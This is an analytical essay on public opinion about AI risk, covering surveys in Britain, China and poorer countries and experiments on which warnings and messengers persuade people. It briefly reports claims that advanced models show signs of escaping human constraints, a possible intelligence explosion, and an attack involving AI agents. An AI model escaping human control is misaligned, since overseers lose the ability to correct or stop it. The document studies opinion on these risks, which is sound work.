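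Age divides people differently abroad than it does in the United States, where adults under 30 are the most hostile to AI. Pew's *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025) found that in most of the countries it examined, people over 50 were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned. The gap was among the widest in Greece, where 59% of older people and 18% of younger ones were mainly concerned. Ipsos found that under-35s were both the most nervous age group and the most excited. Both findings can be true because Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and a young person who feels both strongly may still lean towards excitement.

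### Britain

British opinion is closer to American opinion than to French or German opinion, at least on Ipsos's measures. Only Canadians were less excited about AI than Britons. The British seem to have become less hopeful about AI without becoming much more afraid of it. Between 2025 and 2026, excitement in Britain fell from 37% to 29%, tied with Germany for the largest fall of any country, while nervousness barely changed, from 61% to 62%. The share of Britons who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38%.

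They are also pessimistic about some of AI's effects. Ipsos found that 59% expected AI to worsen online disinformation and 56% expected it to worsen the job market, while 14% expected an improvement in each case. In Pew's 2025 survey, 47% of British women and 32% of British men were mainly concerned about AI.

The warnings of September 2026 may have increased fear somewhat. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* the same week. By October, though, the worries highlighted in YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* were privacy and trust, and half of Britons were using AI every week. Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five were not fans of the AI giants. People can hold all these opinions without having considered whether AI might cause human extinction.

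British support for strict rules goes back to at least January 2025, when YouGov polled Britons for the campaign group ControlAI. Time reported that 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and that 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. ControlAI wants such a ban and chose the subject, so these figures deserve the same caution as the Future of Life Institute's American ones. The 27-point gap between them is more informative than either figure, because both come from the same respondents and the same sponsor. It suggests that many Britons who want safety tests do not support a ban.

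ControlAI has also lobbied Parliament directly. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians, perhaps one in fifteen members of the two houses, had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, according to The Guardian. The list includes only members willing to sign, so an anonymous survey would be better evidence of opinion in Parliament, as it would be for Congress. A survey could also include members who, like the Lords committee that reported on AI, think apocalyptic fears are exaggerated.

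### China

The Chinese public looks very positive about AI. In the Ipsos survey, 85% said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 77% expected AI to improve the country's economy, compared with 24% of Americans.

This optimism doesn't come from a belief that jobs are safe. In China, 52% thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, about twice the American share, yet 55% expected AI to improve the job market. Perhaps many expect to find a better job afterwards, as people might in a country that has grown rapidly for decades.

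There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. Ipsos works mainly online, and online samples in middle-income countries tend to be more urban, educated and well off than the population. Chinese respondents also agreed readily with contradictory statements, and some may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. When Ipsos asked how comfortable people were with AI-made political advertisements, it published results for 31 countries, omitting only China.

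The Ipsos survey has limited relevance to AI safety because it asked about AI products and services. Someone who loves a shopping app can still think a superintelligent system would be dangerous, so the survey provides almost no evidence about Chinese opinion on losing control of AI.

Researchers' views are only slightly better documented. In the AI Impacts surveys, people who had been undergraduates in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk than others did. But Asia includes India, Japan and South Korea as well as China, and many of these researchers may have since moved to American or European universities. Chinese students and engineers who work in China could answer differently, especially if they suspected that their university might see their answers despite a foreign pollster's promise of anonymity.

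In China, official statements are easier to find than honest survey answers. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to a post on LessWrong, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

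The essay is good evidence that the Party now permits high-level talk of human extinction, and it weakens the claim that Chinese leaders would never discuss a slowdown. It isn't evidence of what the public thinks, and it doesn't commit the government to any policy, since ministries can ignore a concern raised in a theory journal.

A Chinese engineer who privately feared losing control of AI had reason to keep quiet in October, but by December could cite the Party's own journal. If surveys show concern rising in China in 2027, some of the increase may come from people who were already worried.

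### AI safety as a rich countries' concern

One objection to AI safety is that it suits countries that have already solved more basic problems. India's government comes close to this view. Britain called its 2023 meeting of governments the AI Safety Summit. When India hosted a later summit in the series, in February 2026, it used the name AI Impact Summit and focused on development. India's national guidelines on AI, published in November 2025, include safety among their principles, but another principle is "Innovation over Restraint".

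Many Indians expect a great deal from AI. Ipsos found that 64% thought it would improve their health, compared with 24% of Britons. In a 15-country poll by the research firm Public First, Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive about AI, and the United States and Canada were the most negative (GZERO Media, 2026).

A person in a poor country can accept everything the AI safety movement says about the danger and still reasonably oppose a pause. Suppose a ten-year pause in AI would lower everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by half a percentage point. Suppose it would also delay better medicine, which would raise a villager's risk of dying from a treatable disease by one point, but a Londoner's by only a tenth of a point because the Londoner already has a good hospital. Overall, the pause would lower the Londoner's risk of dying by 0.4 points and raise the villager's by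 0.5 points.

That is a serious argument against a long pause, but a weak one against most of the movement's demands. A few weeks of testing before release would barely delay the villager's medicine. The calculation also includes only people alive today, and a catastrophe that ended humanity would also take away her grandchildren's future. She has no vote in the countries where the leading companies are based, so her government has reason to want a say in how they manage the risk.

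Poorer people also worry about AI. Indians were more nervous than the average respondent in the Ipsos survey, though a tendency to agree with survey statements may explain some of that. In Pew's 2025 survey, where respondents had to weigh concern against excitement, Brazilians were nearly as concerned as Americans. Among the 29 countries that Bautista and colleagues studied, concern was highest in the Philippines on all three questions. Zhang and Johnson reported in *AI becomes a top global concern* that losing control of AI was among the most common fears in the Public First poll.

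People in poorer countries also want rules for AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people across the 47 countries thought AI regulation was necessary, and that a clear majority in every country supported international law on AI. This suggests that people outside the West would listen to campaigners, although it is far from support for a treaty on superintelligence.

AI safety advocates might not win public support for a treaty that the West runs. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reported that in Pew's latest survey, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka trusted China more than the United States or the European Union to regulate AI. Dario Amodei's plan starts with companies in democratic countries and turns to authoritarian governments last. People in Bangladesh or Pakistan may see that order as a way to keep the technology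 under American control.

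## Which messages and messengers people believe

National surveys mostly record opinions that people already hold. To find out what changes those opinions, researchers have to present the case for AI risk to people and measure their response. Several have done this, and most report that their audiences became more worried. The size of the increase is less certain, because the study with the most striking result also has the weakest design.

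### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a public book talk at Harvard University. He made his case in about 13 minutes, discussed it for another 35 with Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and the two could match the before and after answers of 89.

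The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement was already at 93%, so it had little room to grow, and it rose to 96%. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

Most people (61%) chose the same band both times. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but that makes the change look bigger than it was, since a median can shift when only a few people near the middle change their answers.

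| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Went up | No change | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers to the subject changed their views most, perhaps because the others had already heard the argument. The pattern may also have arisen because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only in the second poll, and someone who has just changed their mind may decide in hindsight that they hadn't known much about the subject. Two experts out of ten are too few to show that the talk put experts off.

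Another 40 people answered the first poll but had no matching second one. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first poll would be about 4 points instead of 6. Some of the 40 may have left early because they were unimpressed.

People who spend an evening on a book with that title are also unusual. Their median estimate began at about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave 5%. So the result is a fair guide to how the argument affects people willing to sit through it, but a poor one to how others would respond. It isn't clear which way the bias runs. Many in the audience were already so worried that they could hardly become more so. A sceptical crowd might have changed their minds more, or they might have left before the end.

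### Three minutes of reading

In a pilot study, Noah Wilson asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk from AI. Twenty were his friends and relatives, and the other 80 came from the opt-in pool Prolific. After an average of three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned, though only 21% said they were much more concerned. About 80% said they were more in favour of federal regulation.

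All 100 people read a warning, so Wilson had no control group, meaning similar people who read nothing or read about something else. The effect of a warning is

effect = change among people who read it − change among similar people who didn't

Answering questions about AI twice can raise people's concern by making them think about it. If concern rises by 5 points among people who read a warning and by 3 among people who read an article about gardening, the warning accounts for only 2 of the 5 points. The Harvard survey provides the change for people who read a warning, but not for people who read something unrelated. Wilson had neither figure, because he didn't ask readers how concerned they were beforehand and instead asked them how the text had changed their concern.

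When people are asked how a text affected their concern, they tend to overstate the effect. Carol, the invented bookkeeper, is somewhat concerned about AI. If she reads one of these texts and a form asks how it affected her, she would have to remember exactly how concerned she was three minutes earlier to answer accurately. It is easier to notice that the text was alarming and tick "more concerned". She can also guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and if he is a relative, she will want to help. If he had asked how concerned she was before and after reading, she might well have given the same answer twice, as most of the Harvard audience did.

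Wilson also misread an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's f) as confirmation that the reading had a moderate impact. In his analysis, that number measures how much the four texts differed in their effects. If all four had doubled everyone's concern, it would have been zero. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest and an explanation of instrumental convergence lowest, but with about 25 readers per text, the differences could easily be due to chance.

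Better-designed studies still find that warnings can change people's views, at least for a few minutes. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction did so in experiments with a control group. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked people about AI, including whether humans risk losing control of it, before and after they read passages on the subject. The passage that warned of AI's dangers substantially changed their views, and they described AI in more human terms after reading it.

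### Extinction or something closer to home

Campaigners need people to write letters and vote, but a warning can change what people believe without getting them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues argue that talking about extinction is a poor way to get people to act. They think people dismiss reminders of death to protect themselves. People also underestimate exponential growth, so stories about AI that rapidly improves itself feel unreal. And they engage most with dangers they can relate to their own lives, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one.

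The paper's best example supports only the last of these reasons. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Those stories were also about death, but people wanted to know more because parents could imagine it happening in their own home. The paper similarly explains the influence of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, by noting that millions of people at the time remembered bombed cities. If that is right, people are put off more by how abstract the risk is than by the subject of death, and a real incident could make loss of control less abstract.

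A real incident seems to have persuaded participants in the focus groups that Engagious ran in July and August 2026. The script for the first round relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals, unlike conservatives, found fairly convincing. The second script replaced them with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer struck them as far-fetched. The script discussed jobs, data centres and harm to children before the attack, so it covered both present and future harms. But Engagious also made other changes, such as openly admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the story of the attack may not fully explain the different response.

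Trippenbach's team tested its own theory on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest overall, and children also scored highly. Existential risk scored lowest. The abstract states that it did worst across all demographics, but it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

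This method ranks messages well because it stops people from calling everything important. But some message has to come last, even if they all work. If a message about jobs would persuade 12 readers in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 11, and most people could sense the difference, jobs would win nearly every comparison. The study had no comparison group that saw no message, and it gave participants no chance to act on what they read. Each theme also had only three messages, and one odd line about an AI therapist dragged down the score for mental health. The paper's focus groups raise a further doubt about jobs, because participants cared a great deal about them but rarely saw them as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

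A randomised trial can give better evidence, because each group reads about only one harm and nobody has to compare several. Social Change Lab, which commissioned the surveys on climate protests, proposed a trial with eight groups in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. It planned to measure whether people would sign a petition or join a campaign. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the lab's results from 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Willingness to act scored 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

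This is the best evidence for Trippenbach's view of extinction, but a score of 14 doesn't mean that extinction is a seventh as effective as the environment. The post gives no signing rates for the separate harms, and a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores were scaled to the best result. If 0 stood for 20% of people signing and 100 for 30%, extinction would still have persuaded 21% to sign. And if the lab kept to eight equal groups, the difference in signing rates between any two would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the trial would miss small differences.

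The two studies' results are consistent on extinction but not on jobs. Jobs came first in the United States and well behind the environment in Britain, though the American test had no environmental theme. Concrete harms clearly aren't interchangeable, and the harm people worry about most may not be the one that gets them to sign something. According to the LessWrong post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial.

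Making a danger sound closer may not help either. Rethink Priorities had suggested that campaigners argue harder for urgency, because so many people who rejected the extinction statement said that AI wasn't a threat yet. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told three randomly assigned groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away, perhaps because they didn't believe the date.

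Vivid messages seem more promising. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which the most compelling story was about a single victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was invented, while the others came from news reports. So a hypothetical message can work if people can picture it.

For a petition drive aimed at the general public, then, extinction is probably a poor opening line. That doesn't make it a poor argument everywhere. The LessWrong post itself grants that ControlAI used it to win over British parliamentarians. (The post is less reliable on trends. It cites the Seismic Foundation for a fall in concern about loss of control from 67% to 36% in two years, while the paper by Seismic's own staff describes that concern as steady at around 60%.)

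The choice of message also seems to matter less when people are only asked whether they agree with a policy. In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute found the same majority for binding oversight under every framing, and 86% supported a guaranteed off switch.

### Whom people trust

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. Seventy-four percent said not so much (29%) or not at all (45%). Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot.

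The question was about the leaders in general, not their warnings. Someone who wouldn't trust Altman with their data could still believe him when he calls his own product dangerous, since people don't usually criticise what they sell. But anyone who thinks the warnings are advertising won't believe them. Liking a messenger isn't enough to make people accept the message. Republicans view Musk favourably, according to Navigator Research, yet the conservatives in the focus groups were unmoved by a script that cited him.

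In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. Their answers included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies, and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. Technology companies ranked fourth among the bodies people thought should determine how advanced AI develops, which suggests that many people who distrust the companies still expect them to have a say.

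AI scientists have a reputation problem of their own. In a study published in PNAS Nexus, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans rated them below both climate scientists and scientists in general. The study used five dimensions:

- Credibility: whether scientists are competent and trustworthy.
- Prudence: whether they avoid creating new problems through their work.
- Lack of bias: whether they keep their politics and interests out of their conclusions.
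- Self-correction: whether they find and fix their mistakes.
- Benefit: whether their work helps the country and people like the respondent.

People who rate scientists well on these dimensions are more likely to support public funding for science. AI scientists' ratings suffered most on prudence, because many people think their work has unintended consequences. The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found the same worry about AI in science. Opinions of AI scientists were less partisan than opinions of climate scientists, so AI scientists should find it easier to speak to both parties.

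The low score for prudence is awkward for AI safety because someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless already believes part of the warning, but has less reason to trust the judgement of the scientist who gives it. A score that predicts support for funding may not predict whether people believe a warning. The respondents may also have been thinking of engineers at OpenAI rather than the university researchers whom people told the Future of Life Institute they trusted.

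Scientists might be more persuasive as a group. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement raised support for AI that serves the public good. The experiments draw on the gateway belief model, a theory that people adjust their opinions to match experts' when they learn that the experts agree. Campaigners could honestly say that most AI researchers think safety research deserves a higher priority, but they couldn't claim a consensus on extinction risk, because researchers are badly split on it.

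### The same words from different people

A test of a messenger should keep the words the same and change only the name attached to them. Nobody seems to have published one that compares a former employee, an academic, a company head and a cleric as sources of the same warning about AI. Field's reading experiment with experts came fairly close. One passage was by Stuart Russell, a professor who wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI. Reactions to the two hardly differed, but any difference could have come from either the author or the text, because Russell's passage summarised the fears about alignment while Aschenbrenner's told a vivid story about the near future.

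*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) draws on the closest thing to a proper test of which messengers people believe, an experiment by Hoogeveen and colleagues that was not about AI. In it, 10,195 people in 24 countries rated the credibility of impressive-sounding nonsense about the cosmos, attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. On average people found the physicist more credible, a result known as the Einstein effect, but the difference was smaller among religious people.

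That smaller lead gives some support to the idea that people listen to those like themselves. The physicist's overall lead counts against it, since hardly anyone is a particle physicist. When a message is nonsense, people also have little to judge except the speaker. They can judge a warning that describes a real attack by AI agents partly on its content, so the speaker may matter less.

Other evidence for the idea is mostly indirect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites research going back to the 1940s in which voters took cues from respected people in their own communities. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal by a communications specialist, would study which messengers suit which audiences, but it has no results yet. In *UK Compass*, a 2026 study of British opinion, a former teacher in Lancashire said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." The study tested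 policy messages, not the people who deliver them, though she might well prefer to hear about AI from a neighbour.

Other evidence suggests that people can believe messengers who are unlike them. American women are more worried about AI than men are, even though most of the famous people warning about it are men. Jacob Coxon, a young AI researcher, had little in common with most people who saw his thread. His willingness to leave before his equity vested may have added more to his credibility than any resemblance to his readers.

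The idea may remain untested partly because measuring the effect of likeness takes so many participants. Suppose 500 people read a warning from a pastor and 500 read the same warning from a professor, then rate their concern on a five-point scale. With a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1.1), the margin of error on the gap between the two groups is about 0.14 points. To test whether the pastor does better among churchgoers than among everyone else, the researcher has to compare two gaps, each from half as many people, which doubles the margin to 0.27. Getting it back down to 0.14 would take 4,000 readers. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction moved people by only about a quarter of a point. The difference between one messenger and another is probably smaller than that, so a study of 1,000 people would be likely to miss it.
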